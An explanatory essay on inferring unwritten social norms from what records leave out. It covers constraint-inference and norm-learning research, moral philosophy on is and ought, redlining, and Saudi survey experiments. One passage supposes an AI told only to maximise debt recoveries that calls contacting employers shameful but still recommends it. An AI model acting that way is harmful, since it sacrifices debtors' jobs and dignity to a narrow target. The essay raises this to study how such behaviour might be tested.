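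*Constraint inference* identifies forbidden actions from the rewarding actions that capable decision-makers avoid. A program that infers values from choices would attribute the expert's avoidance of the bridge to dislike. A constraint learner would keep the original measure of reward and add a rule against using the bridge. At the water company, it would rule out telling the employer, however bad the other options were.

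### Finding the ban that explains the most

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of possible actions, a measure of reward and a record of what experts did. They assume that experts usually choose rewarding actions but sometimes choose worse ones. For a single decision, their formula is

P(action) = exp(reward) ÷ sum of exp(reward) over all permitted actions

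Forbidding an action makes every remaining action more likely, because the probabilities must still add up to one. If the experts never took the forbidden action, the ban makes their record more likely. The program therefore searches for the ban that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the experts did.

For the water company, we again weight each action by exp(recovery/20). As we saw, clerks with no ban would make a call worth 117 euros in about 72 per cent of the cases where they could, and leave the other 28 per cent blank. Clerks under a ban would leave every case blank. Each open case without a call is therefore about 3.6 times as likely under a ban (1 ÷ 0.28).

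These factors multiply, so ten blank cases favour a ban by about 380,000 to one. After all 400, the factor has more than 220 digits. But it depends heavily on how much money a call would have brought in:

| Recovery from a call | Chance of a call without a ban | Factor favouring a ban, one blank case | Factor, ten blank cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 0.8% | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 57 euros | 12% | 1.13 | 3.5 |
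| 90 euros | 41% | 1.7 | 190 |
| 117 euros | 72% | 3.6 | 380,000 |

The method can therefore separate forbidden options from poor ones if it has the right values. Scobee and Sastry tested it on a simulated grid where the walker had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The true rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, but the program did not infer this ban because the walker would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed.

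### How many bans are too many?

If the program may infer a ban on any combination of actions, the best explanation is always that everything missing from the record was forbidden. Scobee and Sastry suggest limiting the search to a library of plausible rules, or penalising large sets of bans. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of their formula with such a penalty, where the setting α controls how much each additional ban counts against an explanation.

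In their own tests, Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit too little. They measure fit with the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far a predicted pattern of behaviour is from the observed one. Forbidding calls to employers would lower it by the natural logarithm of 3.6, or about 1.3, per open case, far above the threshold of 0.1 they chose for their main tests.

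Averaging over the whole log would give a different answer, because staff could not have called an employer in 9,600 of the 10,000 cases. The average improvement would be only 0.05, and the program would miss the ban. If the average covered only cases where the option was open, the program would, with the same threshold, treat as forbidden any unused option worth more than about 52 euros. But staff might have ignored such an option simply because an instalment plan brings in 70 euros.

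Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program inferred from their paths that something was in the middle of the room, but it also inferred three bans on places that were not part of the obstacle.

The researchers had first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle, which gave the program data on what the walkers wanted. An investigator could get a comparable baseline from an office whose staff had no norm against calling employers. If its debtors were similar to those of the office under study, its records would show how much money the calls recover and how often clerks choose to make them.

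### The same proof for an idea nobody had

Suppose the company could also have collected the money on the customer's payday. This would have brought in 117 euros in the same 400 cases, but nobody thought of it. Each blank case again favours a ban by a factor of 3.6, so the program assigns the same probability to a ban on payday collection as to a ban on telling the employer. The more profitable an overlooked idea is, the higher the probability the program assigns to a ban on it.

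The formula compares only two explanations, a ban and a free choice by people who knew all their options. It treats a law, a missing telephone number and a lack of imagination alike. Scobee and Sastry deliberately define constraints this broadly. In their car example, a speed limit rules out driving above 100 km/h, and a weak engine rules out accelerating faster than 4 metres per second squared. A program that predicts the car's motion can treat both as limits, but a company deciding whether to try something new needs to know which kind of limit it has found.

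If the four clerks each followed their own routine, the factor for the whole log would be only 3.6^4, or about 170. That is still strong evidence against a free choice between known options, but it doesn't help distinguish a norm from an oversight.

### Do offices meet the assumptions?

Constraint inference works best when we know the reward and the decision-makers knew their options and chose nearly as well as they could. Scobee and Sastry's method also requires a record with no violations. Offices rarely meet all of these conditions.

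The reward of 117 euros came from a line drawn through three other actions, and the log contains nothing to check it against. Even accurate reward figures may measure the wrong thing. A program that measured only the wage bill would infer that Bewley's managers were forbidden to cut pay. If it measured profit, including the output lost to resentment, it might find that cuts were unprofitable, which would explain their absence without a prohibition.

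The formula assumes near-optimal decisions, but it copes fairly well with random mistakes. Even if clerks barely responded to money, with weights of exp(recovery/200), they would still call employers about 30 per cent of the time, and 400 blank cases would still be strong evidence that they weren't choosing freely. Habit is a bigger problem because it makes people avoid the same option repeatedly. If the Singapore doctors often left diabetes treatment unchanged out of inertia, a program that assumed their decisions were nearly optimal would wrongly look for a rule to explain it.

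A program can learn a prohibition from a gap in the records only if staff knew about the option and the programmer put it on the program's list of options. If nobody lists "tell the debtor's employer", the program can't infer a ban on it. This does no harm if the program can only choose from the list, but a program that writes its own letters could still threaten to tell the employer.

Scobee and Sastry's rule assumes that people never break a prohibition, so a single violation is enough to rule one out. A few of the farm workers in Odisha accepted a pay cut in public. Under this rule, there could be no ban on taking the lower wage, although the experiment gives good evidence of a norm against it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness and suggest that later methods should allow for prohibitions that people occasionally break. At the water company, one logged call would make the program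 drop the ban.

### New methods, mostly tested on robots

A record of experts' good behaviour contains no examples of what they had to avoid. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method, *Counterfactual KKT*, that generates those examples. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. Roughly, if a small change to the best permitted solution would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change.

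The program first learns from the experts' record how actions change the situation. It then randomly changes the actions in a short stretch of expert behaviour and predicts what would have happened. If an altered version earns a higher reward than the expert's, the program treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. It trains a neural network to separate these examples from what the expert did.

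Zhang and colleagues prove that this reasoning is sound if the expert's behaviour was the best possible under the rules and the predictions are exact. Any alternative that earns a higher reward must then break a rule somewhere. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they checked the invented examples against the true rules of five simulated robot tasks. In every task, at least 92 per cent of the examples contained a violation.

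In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.71 with the new method and 0.43 with an earlier method that also had data from possibly unsafe behaviour. On the robot tasks, robots trained with the new method broke the hidden limits 35 to 97 per cent less often than those trained with the earlier one.

But the method requires a known reward. When the program had to learn the reward too, a four-legged robot broke its joint-speed limit in about 89 of every 1,000 steps, up from 15. Additional training on how small changes in behaviour affect the reward reduced this to 67.

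At the water company, the program would predict that a call to the employer would yield 117 euros and mark the call as forbidden because 117 is more than 90. It would do the same with payday collection. The proof doesn't apply here, because staff who overlooked payday collection were not doing the best they could.

A better clue to a norm is that people with different aims all obey it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate shared constraints from individual aims. They simulated two kinds of walker on a small grid, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, and forbade both from entering water. They gave the program 20 unlabelled paths, ten from each kind.

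The program infers which kind of walker took each path, estimates each kind's preferences, and uses these estimates to improve its inferences. It also marks an unvisited square as forbidden if this makes the full set of paths sufficiently more likely. The program correctly found the water and broadly recovered the walkers' preferences, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither kind had happened to visit.

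Allowing for two kinds of walker with different tastes helped only slightly. Over 50 runs, 87 per cent of the squares the program marked as forbidden were actually forbidden, compared with 86 per cent when it modelled all walkers as having the same tastes.

The idea is still useful for offices. Suppose one clerk earns a bonus for every euro recovered, another wants a quiet day, and neither ever calls an employer. The low value of calling to one clerk can't explain why the other doesn't call either. But a law against calling could explain both, as could neither clerk having thought of it. The method also requires researchers to specify in advance how many kinds of people there are, and it can't represent a rule that people sometimes break.

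*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes a program that learns from demonstrations without trying to list the prohibitions. The program estimates how much each situation resembles those in the demonstrations. It penalises unfamiliar situations, and its training discourages it from valuing actions there more highly than comparable demonstrated ones. Unlike an offline learner, it also practises in a simulator.

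A person controlled simulated robots and cars with a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks. The new program's violation score was 30 to 92 per cent lower than that of a standard learner that ignored safety. It still ranged from 29 to 70, while the person's was zero in every task. The program also earned less reward than the person on three tasks, and its reward was negative on two of them.

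This approach is closer to pessimism than to finding a rule, because it would steer the program away from calling an employer but just as strongly from any harmless action missing from the demonstrations. All three 2026 methods were tested in simulations where the researchers knew the true prohibitions, and nobody has a verified list of an office's tacit norms to test against.

### Learning from how people react

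People can often recognise a norm after seeing very little. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about two short scenes. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who sees this, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. The other works the same way, except that someone drops crumpled paper in the street.

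Participants thought a norm less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, but more likely again if an onlooker then objected. A log that recorded only the violation would omit the objection that changed their minds.

Tan and Ong compared these judgements with models that explained people's actions by norms, personal desires or both. For littering, the model with both had a correlation of 0.93 with the average judgements, compared with 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. For the trays, desires alone did as well as the full model, so that scene gives weaker evidence that people need the idea of a norm to explain what they see.

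Many participants were also already certain of the norm before anyone in the story had acted. They knew a lot about trays and litter from their own lives. A program with only a log starts without that knowledge.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built a learner on a similar idea. In their simulated world, characters pick apples, and a river becomes polluted unless somebody cleans it. Three experienced characters follow up to five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's land. A newcomer watches them and considers 68 possible norms.

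For each possible norm, the newcomer works out how the others would probably act if they were following it. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in that norm. It assumes that everyone shares the same norms, so it can combine evidence from all three characters, and an occasional violation doesn't force it to abandon a norm. When the characters practised all five norms, the newcomer's beliefs developed as follows:

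| Share of the run observed | Practised norms it had learned | Share of its accepted norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had identified most of the real norms, but about two-thirds of the norms it inferred did not exist. Longer observation made this worse. Some of the false norms were close to real ones, because the list contained overlapping rules with different pollution limits. The learner judged each rule separately, so finding one good explanation didn't lower its confidence in the others.

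Other mistakes happened because the occasion to act never arose, as with the first-aid book without any burns. The newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. No such rule existed, but the others kept the river clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

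The newcomer also missed a real norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The newcomer still gave this norm a probability of only about 0.4 at the end of the run.

A false norm can become real if learners copy each other. In another test, three newcomers began without established norms, tried out possible ones and watched each other. They agreed on a shared set, including many norms that served no purpose. Something similar could happen at the water company if a program wrongly forbids payday collection and then handles the next 10,000 cases, because its own decisions would add to the evidence for the ban.

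### Can text supply what the log leaves out?

Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models to estimate how likely a norm is before the learner sees anyone act. A language model could also judge whether an action complies with a norm written in ordinary language, or translate a legal document into precise rules. Their experiments don't test these proposals.

Text would be a valuable addition to the log, because 400 blank cases raised the probability of a norm against calling employers only from 30 to 37 per cent. Text could change the starting probability. Suppose complaints, advice columns and news stories about debt collectors led a language model to set it at 60 per cent, with the remainder divided among the other explanations in the same proportions as before. The 400 blank cases would then raise it to about 68 per cent.

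Now suppose that the same texts contained no sign that anyone objected to payday collection, and the model put the chance of a norm against it at 2 per cent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the same 400 blanks would raise this only to about 3 per cent. The log looks identical for the two actions, so the difference comes entirely from the text. (These figures are invented too.)

A norm can be tacit in an office and still appear in writing elsewhere. The staff manual may never mention employers, but a debtor might write to a newspaper about how humiliating it was to have their employer called about the debt. Such writing can also include reasons, which would help distinguish a norm from a law or an oversight. Someone who writes "they had no right to tell my boss" may be making a legal claim, whereas "how could they tell my boss?" sounds more like shame.

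But people write more about broken norms than about those everyone follows, so the most firmly obeyed norms may also leave little trace in text. Some groups also produce more text than others. A language model's training data may include plenty about workers who resent strikebreakers but not the going rate for a day's weeding in a village in Odisha. The model may also learn what people claim to value rather than what they do, and those claims can change with new information. Tetlock's participants opposed organ sales less firmly after they heard about the lives at stake.

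A program may identify the norm correctly and still not follow it. Oldenburg and Tan treat learning a norm and being motivated to follow it as separate problems, and they gave their newcomer a built-in penalty for breaking norms. If the water company's program subtracts a penalty K for calling an employer, it will choose to restrict the water instead only when K is more than 27 euros (117 − 90). A program told only to maximise recoveries has a K of zero, so it could describe the call as shameful and still recommend it.

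Asking a language model whether the call is acceptable would therefore be a poor test of how it would behave as a clerk. A better test would be to give the model the clerk's job and a recovery target, then count how often it contacted employers. The instructions should leave out the norm, as the real clerks' instructions do.

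## Does a norm found in a gap say what ought to be done?

Suppose the water company's investigator has ruled out the other explanations and concludes that staff have a norm against telling customers' employers about debts. The manager then asks whether the company should never make such calls.

Her findings don't answer that, because they establish only the first of these claims:

- The staff have a norm against the calls.
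- The staff, the debtors or the public personally think the calls are wrong.
- The company ought not to make the calls.

A clerk can obey a norm that she privately thinks is silly, and a whole town can sincerely endorse a cruel one.

### The missing premise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. He thought they owed readers a reason for the change. Most philosophers take him to mean that factual statements alone cannot establish a moral conclusion.

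The argument "Our staff have a norm against telling employers, so we ought not to tell employers" needs another premise, such as "we ought to follow our staff's norms". That premise isn't about what anyone did, so no log could establish it. It is also too broad, because it implies that an American bank in 1950 ought to have gone on refusing mortgages to Black families.

A narrower premise is more plausible. The manager might believe that a company ought not to humiliate people for money. But then his conclusion doesn't depend on the norm, because the calls would be wrong even if every clerk made them. He might instead believe that long-standing restraint usually protects something, or that customers are entitled to rely on it. On either view, the norm helps to show what he ought to do.

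Moving from "there is a norm" to "people endorse it" requires facts about what people privately think, not a moral premise. Those facts are hard to get when everyone obeys.

### What endorsement adds to a habit

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined an observer who watches traffic and learns that cars usually stop at a red light. The observer treats the light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called the drivers' attitude the *internal point of view* and argued that it separates a rule from a mere habit. Someone who has only the water company's log is in the observer's position.

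People can accept a rule in Hart's sense without thinking it morally right. He noted that they may do so out of self-interest, out of tradition, or because they want to do what others do. Courts that look for opinio juris are looking for a similar kind of acceptance, which can also exist without moral approval.

Bicchieri's definition of a norm allows even more private disagreement, since a clerk may obey only because of what she expects of her colleagues. If every clerk obeys for this reason, the norm can survive even if none of them agrees with it. An investigator should therefore ask the clerks both what they think of the calls and what they believe their colleagues think.

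### Why old restraint might be wise

Edmund Burke, criticising the French revolutionaries in 1790, argued that each person's stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over centuries. The economist Friedrich Hayek later suggested how customs could come to contain knowledge that nobody can state. In his account, groups try different rules, often for bad reasons, and those whose rules work tend to prosper and be copied. Their members can then benefit from a rule without knowing what it does.

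The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root crop containing chemicals that release cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave it for days before baking it. A cook who saw no purpose in these steps and only boiled the manioc would remove the bitter taste and feel fine at first, but the remaining poison could damage her health over years. She might never connect her illness to the steps she had skipped.

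G. K. Chesterton argued that reformers who find a fence across a road and cannot see what it is for should not remove it until they have found out. A program makes the mistake he warned against when it recommends calling employers because it found no reason in the log not to.

We can use Bayes' rule to see how much a long-standing norm should count as evidence of harm. Suppose the manager thinks the calls are equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If offices are three times as likely to develop a norm against harmful acts as against harmless ones, the norm raises the probability of harm from 50 to 75 per cent. But that ratio depends on whether somebody notices the harm and can change the rule. If the people who suffer have no influence on the office, the ratio may be close to one, in which case he learns almost nothing from the norm's age.

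Hayek's process can also fail because rules may last for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. Some norms persist because they serve a purpose, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many others are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Manioc is a favourable case for Hayek because a family that prepares it badly suffers the consequences itself, whereas when a bank refuses good borrowers, most of the harm can fall on the borrowers.

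A pointless rule may still have a use. In a 2022 simulation by Raphael Köster and colleagues, learning programs gathered berries, including one kind that poisoned them after a delay. They learned to avoid the poison sooner when their group also punished eating a harmless kind, because the extra rule gave them more practice at following and enforcing rules. This is a reason for caution about scrapping "silly" rules, although the benefit to the group is little comfort to someone punished for a harmless act.

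### Can expectations create a duty?

A norm can also matter because people have come to rely on it. From 1947, the British government consulted the staff of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, about important changes to their conditions of work. The missing action, for nearly four decades, was a major change imposed without consultation. Then in 1984, without consulting the staff, the government banned them from belonging to national trade unions. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the regular practice of consultation would normally have given the staff a legitimate expectation of being consulted, but that national security outweighed it in this case.

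This seems to cross Hume's divide between "is" and "ought". The philosopher John Searle argued in 1964 that promises do the same, because if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. His critics replied that it follows only if people ought to keep their promises. Expectations need a similar premise. In the GCHQ case, it is that a government should not upset arrangements on which it has taught people to rely, which few people would find hard to accept.

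The water company's debtors might have a similar claim. Suppose they named their employers on a form to prove they could afford an instalment plan, because they knew the company never contacted employers. A call would then exploit their trust as well as embarrass them. The manager would therefore have a reason not to call that would not exist if the company had always made such calls.

An expectation alone does not create a duty. Many white homeowners in 1950 expected that no Black family could buy the house next door, and some had paid more for their own homes because of that expectation. Banks did not owe it to them to keep excluding Black buyers. Whether an expectation creates a duty depends on whether people were entitled to form it, which is another moral question we can't answer from a record.

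### A quilt instead of a single truth

Some researchers at Google DeepMind want to give social norms a much larger role in *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that ethical disagreement is permanent, even among rational people with enough time and information. They think societies hold together through conventions, norms and institutions that let people live with this disagreement.

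On this view, an AI system behaves badly when it does something inappropriate to its setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. The proposal is that developers give systems more information about their context, communities help set the norms for the systems they use, systems keep adapting to approval and disapproval, and many overlapping bodies share authority over the systems.

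Leibo and colleagues also argue against sorting norms into important ones and silly ones. People inside a culture learn both kinds together and punish violations of both in the same way, so they can't reliably tell which rules cooperation depends on. If that is right, a company should not be very confident that its staff's norm is a mere quirk.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, raised several objections to *Societal and technological progress*. One wrote that some practices are atrocities, and would push back against a community that considered them essential to its culture rather than compromise with it. Others thought the essay misdescribed its opponents, because people who worry about AI catastrophe mostly aren't searching for an objective morality and would be happy with a powerful system that reliably didn't kill everyone. Another reader expected AI systems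 to become far more capable than people, which raises the question of who could sanction them for breaking a norm.

The essay answers the charge of relativism by arguing that methods for managing conflict can be studied rigorously even though norms differ. It accepts widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but as practical principles that protect coexistence, not as timeless truths. In the discussion, its authors added that inappropriate behaviour could do far more damage as people give AI systems more authority, so the proposal covers more than polite chatbots.

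These replies help, but they rely on the premise Hume would have asked for, that people ought to avoid destabilising conflict. That premise is good, but not always the most important one. The US government overrode local norms and provoked a great deal of conflict when it enforced school desegregation after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Someone who wanted only to keep the peace in 1957 might have told the Black students to wait. Leibo and colleagues use the enforcement of desegregation as an example of how coercion can make people obey a law they dislike.

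*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats even rationality as conformity to a community's standards of reasoning. If so, nobody can judge a culture's norms from outside all cultures. But the argument for the theory would then also rest on one community's standards, and readers with other standards would have no further reason to accept it. A pragmatist could accept this and ask only whether the theory is useful.

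A further practical difficulty is that current AI systems are not very good at learning unfamiliar norms. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language models into simulated places such as a café, where the other characters followed a hidden, arbitrary rule and a red cross marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the best model completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of tests. The models sometimes learned from their own punishments but made little use of other characters' punishments.

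In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), newcomers had to learn a group's rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, before the others would share their reasoning. The group also had quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers that learned the rule well tended to copy the quirks too, even when the researchers penalised them for it, though those using methods that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less. A system like this, when interpreting gaps in an office's records, could mistake the office's habits for its moral norms.

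### Loans that banks did not make

The records of American mortgage lenders in the mid-twentieth century had a gap where loans in Black neighbourhoods should have been. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, insured mortgages so that banks could lend more safely. In its 1938 manual, it told valuers that a neighbourhood needed to keep the same social and racial classes to remain stable. Many private lenders avoided the same areas. People call the practice *redlining*, after the red ink another federal agency used to mark the areas it rated riskiest on its maps. Historians disagree about how much lenders used those maps. Congress banned racial discrimination in housing loans in 1968.

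Part of this norm was written down, so it was less tacit than the water company's, but most of the methods for finding norms would have found it. Constraint inference would have done especially well, because banks gave up money by refusing reliable borrowers. The program would have correctly inferred a prohibition, but a bank that obeyed it would have continued the injustice. A pessimistic learner would have avoided the same loans because it had so little data on them.

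The norm also helped to create evidence that seemed to support it. If no bank will lend in an area, owners struggle to sell or repair their houses, and prices fall. Loans there then become riskier, so even a banker with no racial prejudice could refuse them after looking at the figures. Chesterton's reformer might mistake this risk for the reason behind the norm, although the norm had helped to cause it.

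Endorsement wouldn't have justified this norm either. Many white bankers, valuers and homeowners sincerely approved of it. A survey of everyone who enforced it might have found near-unanimous support, because the people the norm excluded would not have been among them.

Even the people a norm harms may accept it. Lukes argues that the most effective use of power prevents grievances by shaping what people want and can imagine, which goes further than keeping a complaint off a council's agenda. Amartya Sen cites a 1944 health survey in Bengal, taken the year after a famine. About half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although they were badly deprived. They may have learned to expect so little that they didn't count their condition as illness.

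This argument is useful but easy to abuse, since it lets a critic dismiss any agreement he dislikes as the product of power. It is more convincing when there is separate evidence of harm, such as medical examinations of the widows, and when people change their minds after learning about alternatives. Without such evidence, the critic should consider that these people may understand their own lives better than he does.

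### Dissent that people keep to themselves

People may also obey a norm and defend it in public while disliking it in private. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification* and used it to explain why the collapse of communism in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone.

Ten clerks might all privately disagree with an office norm. Two of them would object if one colleague already had, a third if two had, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. Nobody objects, so the norm appears to have unanimous support. If one of the first two objected anyway, the other would join her, then the third, until all ten had objected. Before that, the office's records would be identical to those of an office where all ten approved of the norm.

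In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final say over whether their wives took a job. In their 2018 national survey of young married men, only 4 per cent had a wife who worked outside the home. This figure does not by itself show that nearly all the others opposed it.

The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and invited them to a hotel in groups of about 30. The men in each group came from the same area, and on average each knew half the others. They answered questions anonymously on their phones, sitting so that their neighbours could not see the screens. Eighty-seven per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and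 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

A random half of the men then saw the true figure for their group. Afterwards, every man could choose between a five-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381 of them.

| Outcome | Not shown the true figure | Shown the true figure |
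|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the correction put more women into work. The telephone results also depend on the husbands' own reports. But the pattern in sign-ups fits the explanation. Sign-ups rose from 21.4 to 33.5 per cent among men who had not overestimated the others' support, and didn't rise among those who had, although the second group was small and the difference between the two groups was not statistically clear.

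The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of about 1,500 men in the national survey a list of political statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Some lists included the statement about women's work and others didn't, so the researchers could estimate support from the difference in the average counts without knowing any individual's view. The estimate was 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when they asked directly.

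In a further experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Some of the women were first told how many men supported women's work. These women were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the malls, from a baseline of 18 per cent, and 11 points more likely to turn up for work there.

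Men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives guessed much less accurately than those who often did, so the lack of discussion helped sustain the norm. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation of support among male and female students in Riyadh, but found different patterns in views on how women's work affects the family. People may agree that women should be allowed to work and still worry about how a job would affect their own household. This could help explain why two-thirds of the men who learned the true figure still took the gift card.

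The Saudi gap was due at least partly to a norm that few of the men endorsed. But the women would have had just as good a claim to be free to work if 87 per cent of the men had been opposed, so that claim does not depend on the men's private support.

### How life insurance became respectable

In the early nineteenth century, few Americans insured their lives, although merchants routinely insured ships and buildings. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer argues that cost and poor information can't fully explain this. Many people thought it sacrilegious to put a price on a life or to profit from a death. Sales rose sharply in the 1840s, and insurers, with help from some clergymen, came to present a policy as a responsible husband and father's duty to his family. A hundred years later, a man might be criticised for not having one.

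The old norm was partly sensible. In eighteenth-century England, people gambled by buying policies on the lives of strangers and public figures. A stranger with a large policy on your life has a reason to hope that you die, and perhaps to kill you. Reformers kept the part of the norm that protected people and dropped the rest. In 1774 Parliament required the buyer to have a genuine interest in the insured person's survival, and insurers still apply a version of that rule.

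The change in opinion doesn't by itself prove that the later norm is better. The same is true of the changes in attitudes to slavery and to interest on loans. We can call any of these changes progress only because we have reasons other than the change itself.

### Asking before acting

A gap in the records that probably reflects a norm is a reason to ask before taking the unrecorded action, but it doesn't settle whether to take it.

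For the water company, asking is cheap. If calls would bring in 117 euros and restricting the water brings in 90, never calling costs at most 27 euros in each of the 400 cases, or 10,800 euros. Suppose one call in fifty costs a debtor a job that pays 20,000 euros a year. The 400 calls would then cost eight debtors 160,000 euros in the first year. Even if the manager gives this only a 10 per cent chance of being right, the expected loss is 16,000 euros. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the humiliation.)

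The manager should privately ask the debtors as well as the clerks. Like the Saudi researchers, he should also have people guess what the others will answer. A large difference between the guesses and the actual answers would suggest that the norm depends on a misunderstanding. In that case, telling everyone the result may be enough to change the norm.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a philosophical tradition that judges norms by whether people could justify them to each other. The norm against telling employers does well by this test, because a clerk could justify it to a debtor, a manager and a customer who pays on time. Redlining does badly, since no banker could have given a Black family a reason it should accept. The Odisha labourers' norm against undercutting is harder to judge, because it raises pay but leaves some men without a day's work.

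This test can fail too, because a Tukanoan cook might be unable to justify leaving manioc for days and still be right to do it. When nobody can explain a norm and nobody seems to suffer from it, the company could try a small, reversible experiment. It could try collecting on payday, for example, but not calling employers, because a debtor might lose her job and the company couldn't give it back.

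The middle position of asking first is much less attractive when the norm is bad, because the norm stays in force during the investigation. If a bank had paused in 1950 to study its lending, it would have lost little, while the families it turned away would have gone on paying rent. Martin Luther King wrote from a Birmingham jail in 1963 that for Black Americans "wait" had almost always meant "never". Anyone who recommends asking first should set a deadline, and be quicker to act when the norm withholds something from people than when it protects them from harm.

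It also matters whether the people a norm excludes can be asked about it. In 1975, Congress first required American lenders to publish where they had made mortgage loans. Lenders didn't have to report rejected applications, with the applicants' race and income, until Congress extended the law in 1989. Before then, nobody could have used the published figures to find the excluded families and ask them about the norm.
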